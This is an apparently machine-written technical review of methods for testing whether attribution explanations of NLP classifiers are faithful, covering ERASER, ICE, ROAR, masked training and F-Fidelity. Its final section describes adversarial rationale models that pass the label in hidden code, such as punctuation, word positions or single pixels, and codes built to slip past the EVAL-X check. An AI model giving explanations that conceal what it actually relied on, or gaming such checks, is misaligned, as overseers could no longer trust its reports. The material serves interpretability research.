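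Huang and Chan's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models. With Llama, it ranked first only because of BoolQ, where all the scores were far above 1. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM would average 0.550 and plain attention 0.567.

### Testing against random tokens

DeYoung and colleagues reported the scores of random rankings for reference. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) proposed using them as a baseline that explanations must beat.

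One study trained BERT classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on others. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, an attribution method called DeepLIFT had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDb. Scores for random tokens also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLIFT therefore scored 0.04 above random tokens on all three datasets, and its higher scores on SST and IMDb are not evidence that its explanations were more faithful on unfamiliar text. When a model trained on reviews of musical instruments was tested on reviews of groceries, random tokens scored 0.27 and attention scored 0.22. Only attention multiplied by its gradient consistently scored higher than random tokens.

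This comparison is fair only if the random set is the right size. Sun removes the same number of tokens for each type of explanation, because phrase-based explanations otherwise contain more tokens than single-word ones.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. They describe ERASER as offering no comparison with random tokens, which overlooks its random rankings, but those were averages over whole datasets. ICE, short for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, runs a test on each text:

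1. Keep the rationale, usually the top 20% of tokens, and either delete the other tokens or replace them with tokens from other texts. The second operator is called retrieval infill.
2. Calculate how much of the prediction survives, from the model's scores s for the altered text, the full text and an empty text: [s(altered) − s(empty)] / [s(full) − s(empty)].
3. Do the same for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size.
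4. Count the share of random sets that the rationale beats. This is the win rate.

Basu and Chakraborty give the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the rationale. The model's score for "positive" is 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one. When the words outside the rationale are deleted, the score is 0.72, so the normalised score is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. The rationale scores higher than 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. With infill instead of deletion, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", and the model's score falls to 0.61, the normalised score to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

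They applied the test to seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, with up to 500 texts from each. The table shows the win rates for attention, in percent, under deletion and then infill. A win rate near 50% means attention did no better than chance.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
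| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama-3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

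For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention beat random sets of tokens 86.4% of the time under deletion but 42.6% under infill. The gradient's win rate hardly changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. Attention therefore did slightly better than the gradient under deletion and far worse under infill.

That gap of 44 percentage points is nearly twice any other in the table. On the three datasets with short texts, deletion usually gave the higher win rate, but the median difference was only 1.7 points. On the long IMDb reviews, infill gave the higher rate for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves little natural text.

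Basu and Chakraborty also report that explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 deletion configurations, each a combination of model, dataset and attribution method. Fourteen of the 18 used the gradient. In the clearest examples, the gradient ranked "a" highest in a sentence full of praise, and the rationale beat none of the random sets.

### The thresholds and the replacement words

ICE classifies an explanation as "anti-faithful" if its win rate is below 50%, near-random from 50% to 55%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, and faithful above 60%. Basu and Chakraborty chose these cut-offs themselves but do not apply them consistently. They label the infill result in their example weakly faithful, although its win rate is 68%.

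Nine of the 18 "worse than random" cases lie between 45% and 50%. Basu and Chakraborty publish 95% intervals for five other configurations, which extend 1.8 to 5.5 points on either side, so several of these nine cases may be no different from chance. Only two of the 18 are below 40%.

A low win rate does not always mean a bad explanation either. Suppose sentence A is the rationale for the OR model and is compared with single sentences chosen at random. A beats C but ties with B, and it ties with itself when the random draw picks A. Ties do not count as wins, so A wins one time in three. ICE would classify this explanation as anti-faithful, even though A is enough to produce the output. Repetitive reviews could lower the win rate in the same way.

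High win rates also need careful interpretation, because they don't measure the size of each win. Attention for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI had a lower win rate under deletion than the gradient for Llama-3.1 (86.4% compared with 97.2%), but a larger average margin over random sets (3.77 standard deviations compared with 2.50).

The significance test is stricter than the labels. Its p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of random sets, out of n, that do at least as well as the rationale. In the film example, four of the 50 sets do, so p is 5/51, or about 0.098. That would fail the usual 5% standard, though Basu and Chakraborty describe the result as strong faithfulness.

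They also tested BERT with 100 random token sets per text, on five datasets with four attribution methods each. In 17 of the 20 combinations, no text gave a significant result. This may partly reflect the test itself, because the smallest possible p-value with 100 sets is 1/101. If their correction for multiple tests covers all 500 texts in a dataset, either at least 50 texts pass or none do, so a method could beat every random set on 40 texts and still be reported as significant on 0%.

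Other choices can matter as much as how text is removed. Rewording the prompt for GPT-2 changed attention's win rate on SST-2 from 72.7% to 43.4%. GPT-2's accuracy with these two prompts was only 52% and 59%, so there may have been little sound reasoning to explain. Keeping more tokens can also change the conclusion. For GPT-2 on German texts, attention's win rate was 47.2% with the top 10% of tokens and 66.6% with the top half.

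Basu and Chakraborty compared ICE with ERASER-style scores on 120 configurations of ten large models, six reasoning tasks and two scores. They removed or kept steps of a model's written reasoning instead of words. The two approaches disagreed in 53 configurations, or 44%, and in 49 of those only the ERASER-style score was positive. For one Llama model with 70 billion parameters, comprehensiveness was 0.95 on a set of commonsense questions, but the win rate was only 19%. Removing almost any steps damaged the answer, so the high score was little evidence that the chosen steps were especially important.

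The figure of 44% depends on the cut-offs, which were 0.5 for the ERASER-style scores and 55% for ICE. DeYoung and colleagues set no cut-off, and the highest comprehensiveness in their results was 0.437, so every method they tested would have fallen below 0.5. A case with an ERASER-style score of 0.95 and an ICE score of 19% would remain a disagreement under any reasonable cut-offs, but different cut-offs could change the overall figure considerably.

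Infill keeps the text at its original length, but "gorgeous a seductive an" is hardly more natural than "gorgeous seductive". The replacement words can also contain evidence for a label. Basu and Chakraborty excluded words that strongly suggest a label, but their exclusion list had no topic words for AG News, a set of news articles sorted by subject. They estimated that fewer than 0.2% of texts would receive such a word. A check of 490 texts, using a broader definition, found such words in 3.7%. The win rate differed by 3 points between the affected and unaffected texts, which was not statistically significant.

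A list of forbidden words is probably least effective on e-SNLI, because the label depends on how two sentences relate. If infill puts "dog" into a sentence about a man, it may create a contradiction even though "dog" alone does not suggest any label. This could explain part of the 44-point gap, though Basu and Chakraborty did not test it.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators and treating agreement as strong evidence of faithfulness. But two operators can agree because they share a flaw, and both of these give the model unnatural input. A rival method, F-Fidelity, first fine-tunes the model on altered text, whereas ICE has the advantage of testing the model as it is. Basu and Chakraborty did check agreement on a few cases that they considered clearly faithful or unfaithful. For the faithful ones, such as attention for Qwen on IMDb, the main evidence was a high win rate,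 and they had no separate record of which words the model had used.

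## Retraining and training on masked text: separating lost information from strange input

When a tester removes words, a model's confidence may fall because the model lost evidence or because the remaining text is unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, raised the same objection to removal tests for image classifiers. They called this mismatch a distribution shift and argued that testers cannot tell which reason applies if they only run the trained model on altered inputs.

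They measured the problem on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A standard network classified the unaltered test images with 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. Retraining thus recovered about 63 of the 76 lost points, so most of the fall came from unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

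### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model on the original data, and use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
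4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five models each time because results vary between runs.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels, and compare.

If a method finds the important pixels, removing them and retraining the model should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels does. On three image datasets, three common methods did worse than random at every percentage of pixels removed. One was the plain gradient, and another was integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Both had seemed to work when the researchers tested them without retraining. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat random selection.

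The case for retraining also rests on a simulation in which only four of each example's 16 numbers carried information about the label. Removing the other 12 before those four quickly lowered the accuracy of the trained linear model, but a retrained model lost no accuracy until the informative numbers began to disappear. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining had given a good score to a completely wrong ranking of the numbers.

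Although that ranking was wrong about the data, it was partly right about the model. All 16 numbers also contained a shared random disturbance, so a linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" ones to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The best-fitting model would therefore normally give the 12 some weight. The original model probably did depend on them, even though a new model could work without them.

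### Explaining one model and testing another

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained model is no longer the one that produced the explanation. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020), a study of explanations for image classifiers, treats ROAR scores more as an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

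Suppose sentences A and B are equally good clues to a review's label, and a classifier uses only A. A correct explanation names A. If the tester removes A from every review and trains a new classifier, it learns to use B and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation scores poorly.

The opposite error is also possible. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) constructs a case in which the label always equals the first of two features and the second is irrelevant. An accurate explanation of which feature a model relies on will sometimes name the second. A rule that always names the first, without using the model, gets a better ROAR score.

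Song and colleagues found a similar effect in real image classifiers. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, yet one kind of blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74, probably because blurring makes the removed pixels clump together. On a set of bird photographs, removing half the pixels at random left retrained accuracy at 71%, while removing a random rectangle of the same size left it at 28%, although neither method used the model to choose pixels. Removing whole phrases from a text could have a similar advantage over removing scattered words, but they tested only images.

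Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If an attribution method removes different regions for cats and dogs, the shape of the gap may reveal the label.

### Recalculating importance after each round

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text. They replaced words with a mask token instead of deleting them, to keep the text the same length. Their main concern was redundancy, which they illustrated with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A faithful explanation may highlight only "great" if the model ignores the second sentence. But a model retrained without "great" can learn to use "liked" instead, so its accuracy hardly falls.

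Their solution, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of words, retrains the model, and recalculates importance with the new model before masking another 10%. If the new model relies on "liked", a faithful method should rank that word highly, and the next round will remove it. On Hooker and colleagues' simulated data, with a linear model's weights as the explanation, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, but ordinary ROAR did not.

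To summarise the results in one number, they plot the model's performance against the share of words masked, once for the attribution method and once for random words:

score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and performance with everything masked)

A method scores 0% if it does no better than removing words at random, and 100% if its first removals reduce performance to the fully masked level. The experiments used an LSTM with attention and RoBERTa on eight datasets, and the table shows percentage scores for five of them. SNLI is the dataset of sentence pairs that e-SNLI is built on, and bAbI-3 consists of artificial questions whose answers depend on three sentences in the text.

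| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| IMDb | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best for every dataset and model. On SNLI, integrated gradients performed best with RoBERTa but did worse than choosing words at random with the LSTM. Attention did fairly well, contrary to the findings of several earlier studies. On the diabetes notes, which are highly repetitive, the gradient beat random choice only in the recursive version of the test.

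The recursive version deals with redundancy by using an explanation of a newly trained model in every round after the first. This takes the test even further from the original model, since only the first round tests an explanation of it. Madsen, Meade and colleagues accept that their scores describe a type of model, such as RoBERTa trained on SNLI, rather than any particular trained copy.

Recalculating importance doesn't remove all the unintended clues either. Suppose that "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and an attribution method ranks it highly only when the label is positive. Masking then removes "and" from the positive reviews but leaves it in some of the negative ones, so its presence perfectly predicts a negative label. The retrained model can become more accurate as more words are masked, and RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly at 60% masking. The researchers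 argue that this leak can make a method look worse than it is, but not better.

### The influence of the random seed

Hase and colleagues agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem, but they reject the usual account of why. They argue that when a tester replaces words and a single trained model's confidence falls, the replacement undoubtedly caused the fall. The output might have been different if the altered text had been familiar, but that would have required different training data, which would have produced a different model.

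Hase and colleagues argue that when people read that "superb" was important, they expect this to reflect how the model learned to treat the word as evidence. They don't expect it to depend on the random seed (which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data) or the model prior (the tendencies the model has before it learns from the task's data). But the seed and the prior have much more influence on how a model responds to inputs that never occur in training, because it has had no chance to learn how to respond to them. An importance score that compares a real text with such an input therefore partly reflects the seed and the prior. Hase and colleagues call this score "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

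In their example of a BERT model that classifies single words, the seed could even reverse a ranking. Suppose the model gives "superb" a probability of 0.95 for "positive" and "dreadful" a probability of 0.95 for "negative". Two training runs agree on both words and differ only on the mask token, which the tester puts in each word's place:

| Mask token's probability of "positive" | Importance of "superb" | Importance of "dreadful" |
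|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25 | 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65 | 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25 |

The first run makes "dreadful" look far more important than "superb", and the second run reverses the order, even though the two models respond identically to both words.

The argument applies to ERASER's scores as well as to explanations, since both use the model's output for altered text. But Hase and colleagues note that the seed also affects outputs for ordinary text, so the difference is one of degree. The argument's relevance also depends on the question, since someone asking how this particular model reacts to a mask token has no reason to exclude the effects of its seed.

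### Comparing replacements and training on masked copies

Hase and colleagues then looked for the least disruptive way to remove words. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, SNLI and SST-2, and tested five ways of removing a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. They used accuracy as a rough measure of how familiar the altered text was to the model.

Replacing tokens with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to them were the two best methods. On SST-2, replacing each token's vector with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token for BERT, and deleting tokens was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa.

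Averaging over likely replacement words should produce the most natural text, but it was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers combined predictions from ten random removals per text for the other four options but used only one for averaging, which was much slower. Replacement words can also add misleading evidence, which lowers accuracy even if the text looks familiar.

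They preferred to change the training instead. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on altered text and almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing words. On complete texts, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, with the largest loss, 1.5 points, on Evidence Inference.

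The shortened copy keeps the label of the full text, even if the words that justified the label are gone. Hase and colleagues argue that this teaches the model the right response to partial text, which is to estimate how likely each label is given the visible words. Comprehensiveness is then easier to interpret as the confidence the model loses when it has to judge from the remaining words. The training also removes words at random, so a gap in the text carries no clue to the label, unlike in ROAR.

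Training on masked text often made ERASER's scores worse. On BoolQ, the best explanations that random search found had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 with ordinary models and 0.32 with models trained on masked text. On SNLI, sufficiency worsened from −0.02 to 0.15. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar text pushes ordinary models to extreme confidence more easily, which makes it easier for a search to find words that produce a good score. If they are right, the worse scores from the models trained on masked text are more accurate.

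Random search tries up to 1,000 random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score, yet it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Only the researchers' own method, Parallel Local Search, consistently outperformed it. This method starts from ten random sets and repeatedly swaps words in and out, keeping a change only if the score improves. Its largest advantage over random search was 17 points of comprehensiveness, on BoolQ. With a quarter of the computation, Parallel Local Search was significantly better in only seven of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in one.

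These searches optimize the score directly, so their success does not show that the score measures faithfulness. Hase and colleagues discuss an objection by De Cao and colleagues, who describe a model that decides whether a list contains more 8s than 1s. The model has to count every 8 and 1, but a search for the smallest sufficient set would return a single 8. Hase and colleagues reply that the score is at fault, not the search. That seems right, and training on masked text would not fix the score, because a single 8 really is sufficient.

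### Models that can read masked text

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this approach to every amount of masking. During fine-tuning, they left half of each batch intact and masked a random share, from 0% to 100%, of each text in the other half. They tested the method with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on complete texts, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data.

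Ordinary fine-tuned models handle masking badly, as tests on fully masked text show. Only the text's length remains, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. They did worse than that, while the specially trained models reached that level.

The researchers also used a statistical test for unfamiliar inputs to check the partly masked texts that their faithfulness test would use. It compared the model's internal vectors for these texts with its vectors for randomly masked validation texts. Only the specially trained models consistently passed. This check matters because an attribution method does not choose words at random, so training on randomly masked text might not have been enough to make these texts familiar to the model. Passing means only that the test found no evidence that a text was unfamiliar.

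They then masked the top-ranked words in steps, recalculating importance each time as in Recursive ROAR but without retraining. On SST-2, masking the words ranked highest by leave-one-out reduced performance by an average of 51.6 points more than random masking did, compared with 31.8 for integrated gradients and 12.2 for the plain gradient. They conclude that methods based on masking are the most faithful.

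Two things weaken that conclusion. The test removes words by masking them, which favours methods that do the same. The scores of 51.6 and 31.8 also come from versions that distinguish words supporting the label from words opposing it. Without that distinction, the scores on SST-2 were 16.6 for leave-one-out and 13.7 for integrated gradients, so much of the lead over the plain gradient came from the distinction. On bAbI-2, a task like bAbI-3 but with two relevant sentences, the versions that make the distinction scored almost the same, at 40.2 and 40.3.

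The approach solves ROAR's main problem if the developer deploys the specially trained model, because users then receive outputs from the model that the researchers tested. It suits models like RoBERTa, whose original training already includes a mask token. For chatbots, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest further training with masked inputs, or a prompt explaining that parts of the text are missing, but they leave both to future work.

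### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, keep the original model for producing explanations and fine-tune a copy for testing them. Unlike ROAR, they train the copy only once, on randomly masked inputs, so it learns nothing from the choices of any particular attribution method. They also limit how much the test removes to the share that the copy saw removed in training:

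number of tokens removed = min(α × rationale length, β × text length)

Here α is the share of the rationale that the tester wants to remove, and β is the largest share of a text masked during fine-tuning. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, its rationale has 40, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Half the rationale is 20 tokens, but β limits removal to 10% of the text, so the test removes 10 random tokens from the rationale. It then compares accuracy before and after the removal. A matching test removes tokens from outside the rationale.

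To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues made an attribution method steadily worse by adding random errors, which gave them a series of explanations whose correct order they knew in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text. The ordinary removal test sometimes ranked random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. The check depends on the original method being good, because adding errors to a poor explanation may not make it less faithful.

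Removing only part of the rationale keeps the altered text more familiar to the model, but when the text contains redundant evidence, the test can fail to detect that the rationale mattered. In the OR model, either sentence A or sentence B is enough for a "positive" output, so the correct rationale is both sentences. Removing both lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2, but removing a random half leaves one of them, and the output stays at 0.9.

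### A definition that requires training

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make familiarity part of the definition of faithfulness. They require two things of an explanation:

- **Agreement:** its importance scores must predict how much the output changes under a given set of interventions, within a stated margin of error.
- **Validity:** the model must have been trained on, or otherwise explicitly prepared for, the altered inputs that those interventions produce.

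Deleting words from the input of an ordinary classifier fails the second condition, whatever the test's result. Guide Labs built masking into the training of Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that learns by filling in masked text. The developers report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Masking was one of several changes intended to make the model easier to explain, so this figure does not show how masking alone affected performance.

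An explanation can disagree with the model's behavior even when every removal is valid. Suppose we train the OR model on every combination of sentences, so that all removals are valid. Masking A or B alone doesn't change the output, so each gets an importance of 0. These scores sum to 0, which implies that masking both won't change the output either, but masking both lowers it by 0.7. The explanation is faithful for single removals but not for pairs. The definition makes this explicit because it requires researchers to state which interventions they mean.

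### Which model should the test describe?

According to Basu and Chakraborty, F-Fidelity tests whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood altered text, while their own test, ICE, tests the model "as deployed", which they consider the relevant question for an audit. ICE also takes minutes, while fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset.

They are right that an audit should be about the deployed model. If a lender's model relied on a protected characteristic, showing that a retrained copy did not would be no defence. But real loan applications and film reviews rarely have four fifths of their words missing, so how a model handles such text is seldom interesting in itself. Testers study it to infer what the model used when given the whole text. The single-word example shows that this inference can fail even when the right model is tested, because two models that treat every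 real word identically can still give opposite rankings of importance.

When a copy of the model is trained on masked text, its response to missing words is easier to interpret, but fine-tuning may have changed which words it relies on. The small loss of accuracy in Hase and colleagues' experiments does not rule this out, because two models can be equally accurate while relying on different words. Researchers could check how often the copy and the original make the same predictions on complete texts, though agreement would not prove that they rely on the same words.

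Developers usually do better to include masking in training from the start and deploy that model, which makes the two questions much the same. The accuracy losses reported so far are small for classifiers. An outside auditor usually cannot retrain the model, and so has more reason to replace words with others that keep the text natural. Sarpong and Commey favour this approach in principle, but point out that it requires a second model to generate the replacements, which also has to be checked.

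## Adversarial constructions: high scores without better explanations

Training on masked text helps when a model's odd responses to missing words are accidental, but it helps little if someone builds a model to do well on the test or if training itself rewards a shortcut. Researchers have built such models to test how much a good score can show. They have also questioned select-then-predict models, which ERASER treated as faithful without testing.

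### Models that pick their words first

The design comes from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). One network, the selector, reads the whole text and marks each word to keep or drop. A second network, the predictor, receives only the kept words and outputs the answer. Lei and colleagues trained the two together to minimise this cost:

cost = squared error of the prediction + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between keeping and dropping)

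The second term favours short rationales, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words. The selector has no labels for the right words and learns only from how well the predictor does with the words it selects.

They tried this on beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and palate separately. For a beer with five stars for appearance, the selector kept "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Plausibility here is the share of kept words that come from sentences people had labelled as being about the relevant aspect. For appearance, it was about 96% for the selector and 81% for an attention model.

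Keeping or dropping a word is a yes-or-no choice, which makes joint training unstable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, therefore trained the parts separately, in a method called FRESH:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts, and score each token by attention or gradient.
2. Keep the highest-scoring 10% to 30% of the tokens.
3. Train a new classifier on the kept tokens alone.

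When given the 30% of each film review selected by attention scores, the new classifier had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full reviews. On the short sentences of SST, the score fell from 0.90 with the full text to 0.81. Jain and colleagues argue that the importance scores need not be faithful, because the new classifier receives only the selected tokens.

DeYoung and colleagues accepted this argument and called such models "inherently faithful", adding in a footnote that it assumes the two parts are independent. Measuring sufficiency would have been little help anyway, because the predictor already works from the rationale alone. Giving it only the rationale leaves its prediction unchanged, so the score is exactly 0.

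### Passing on the answer in code

Suppose a film review contains one comma and one full stop. The selector reads the whole review and keeps only the full stop if it classifies the review as positive, or only the comma if it classifies it as negative. A predictor trained with this selector can learn that a full stop means "positive" and a comma means "negative", and will then be as accurate as the selector. But the rationale is only a punctuation mark, which doesn't explain why the review is positive or negative.

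Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. The rationale carries information in a form its reader would not expect. The selector could equally encode this information in the position of the kept words or the number of capital letters in them.

A selector can pass the label in code through words that look like an ordinary rationale. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) begin with a selector that keeps the first word for "positive" and the first two for "negative". They then describe a version that is harder to detect, in which an ordinary classifier reads the full text and decides on a label, and the selector keeps the three most positive or three most negative words to match. For the film review it might keep "superb", "moving" and "triumph", as might a selector that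 uses no code. A developer could also train a single network to imitate the classifier and selector together, which would leave no separate classifier for an inspector to find. Yu and colleagues' adversary, which penalises the selector for dropping useful evidence, would not prevent a code, because the selector can keep all the evidence and add a signal to it.

In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, the rationale omits the real reason for the prediction. The writer of an invented review finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" by its length. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. It then sends the predictor the word "disappointed", which people are more likely to mark as a reason than "Iran", and the predictor outputs "negative". Anyone reading the rationale would think the model had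 made an innocent mistake about one word.

### Signs of coding in trained models

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes by training a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the kept words. On IMDb reviews, where chance is 50%, its accuracy was 69.1% for Lei and colleagues' joint design and 54.2% for FRESH. The classifier was less accurate for FRESH on four of the five datasets where they could compare the two designs. They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor used the positions. Positions could help predict the decision even without a code if, say, people who write positive reviews tend to put their verdict at the end.

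Separate training removes the feedback through which two networks could develop a code together, which may explain FRESH's lower figure. It doesn't rule out codes, though, since the disguised selector just described also makes its selections before its predictor learns from them.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that, after ordinary training, correctly classified a beer's appearance as positive with a full stop as its entire rationale. They call the example cherry-picked, but they also ran a broader experiment. They trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy, and then trained a predictor on the selected fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, and they concluded that the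 fragments contained little real evidence about the beer.

That gap probably overstates the problem. A classifier trained on full reviews may do badly on fragments because they are unfamiliar. The predictor trained on fragments also did much worse on new reviews, so it had partly memorised its training data. Still, the experiment shows that high training accuracy is poor evidence that a selector found the right words.

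Zheng, Booth and colleagues tested whether people could follow what selectors do. They replaced single words in SST sentences with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Among cases where the prediction stayed the same, the rationale changed in about 34% for one model and 23% for another. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, roughly what they would get by guessing. Selectors are therefore hard to predict, which would make a code hard to spot, but their instability alone is not evidence that they use one.

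### What the guarantee covers

A defender can reply that the predictor still received only the rationale. Liu and colleagues call this the "certification of exclusion", meaning that dropped words are guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction. The guarantee holds, and ordinary attribution methods provide no similar one.

But it covers only the predictor, while the user receives the output of the whole model, including the selector, which read every word. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" turns the output from negative to positive, so the model used a word that its rationale leaves out. Jain and colleagues concede that their method cannot explain why it selected a particular rationale. Zheng, Booth and colleagues argue that a rationale from a selector nobody understands is no more an explanation than the numbers in a network's hidden layers.

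This suggests that ERASER was wrong to exempt these models from its faithfulness scores. For example, the rationale for a long, enthusiastic review might be one of its many full stops. If a tester deletes that full stop and runs both networks again, the selector still receives the praise as input and can select another full stop. The output would probably not change, so comprehensiveness would be near 0. That low score might have exposed a code that the design permits.

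Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first decides from the full text, a selector then looks for words that support the decision, and a final check tests whether the same predictor gives the same label for those words alone. The rationale can no longer influence the decision because it is chosen afterwards. This design supports a weaker claim, because it shows only that the highlighted words support the label, not that the model ignored the rest. It also has the weaknesses of sufficiency tests. For example, if a model outputs "positive" for an empty text, a rationale containing only a full stop may well pass the check.

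### EVAL-X and the codes it misses

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated coding with a single pixel. They trained L2X, an existing method, to select one pixel from each 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor then identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel carries almost no information about a digit's shape, but with 784 positions to choose from, the selector can easily reserve some for each of the ten digits. They also proved that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under this kind of training keeps at most one feature.

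Codes can also hide a feature that matters for every decision. One medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to a patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the relevant scan and pass on only that scan. The predictor can then infer which rule to apply from the type of scan, so troponin never appears in the explanation. In simulated data with a feature of this kind, three jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in all of them.

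Retraining a model on the selections, as ROAR does with altered inputs, cannot expose a code, because the new model learns it too. Jethani and colleagues therefore introduced EVAL-X:

1. Train a separate evaluator to predict the correct label from inputs in which each feature has a random 50% chance of being hidden.
2. Give it only the features that the explanation selected.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of the original predictor. A sharp fall suggests a code.

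Because the hiding is random, the evaluator cannot learn to infer the label from which inputs a selector chooses. On the single pixels L2X selected, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to chance. For REAL-X, whose predictor also learns from random selections, it fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, designed two codes to pass this check. Both start from a BERT classifier's prediction for a film review and use nothing else from the classifier. The simpler one keeps the words whose frequency in training reviews with the predicted label is highest relative to their frequency in other reviews. A second classifier can then recover the label from these words.

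| Words kept | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The classifier itself was 92.5% accurate. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than ten points as detection, so EVAL-X detected the one-word and five-word codes but missed the longer ones. Jethani and colleagues had referred to a large drop without setting a threshold. With a lower threshold, EVAL-X would also have detected the ten-word code.

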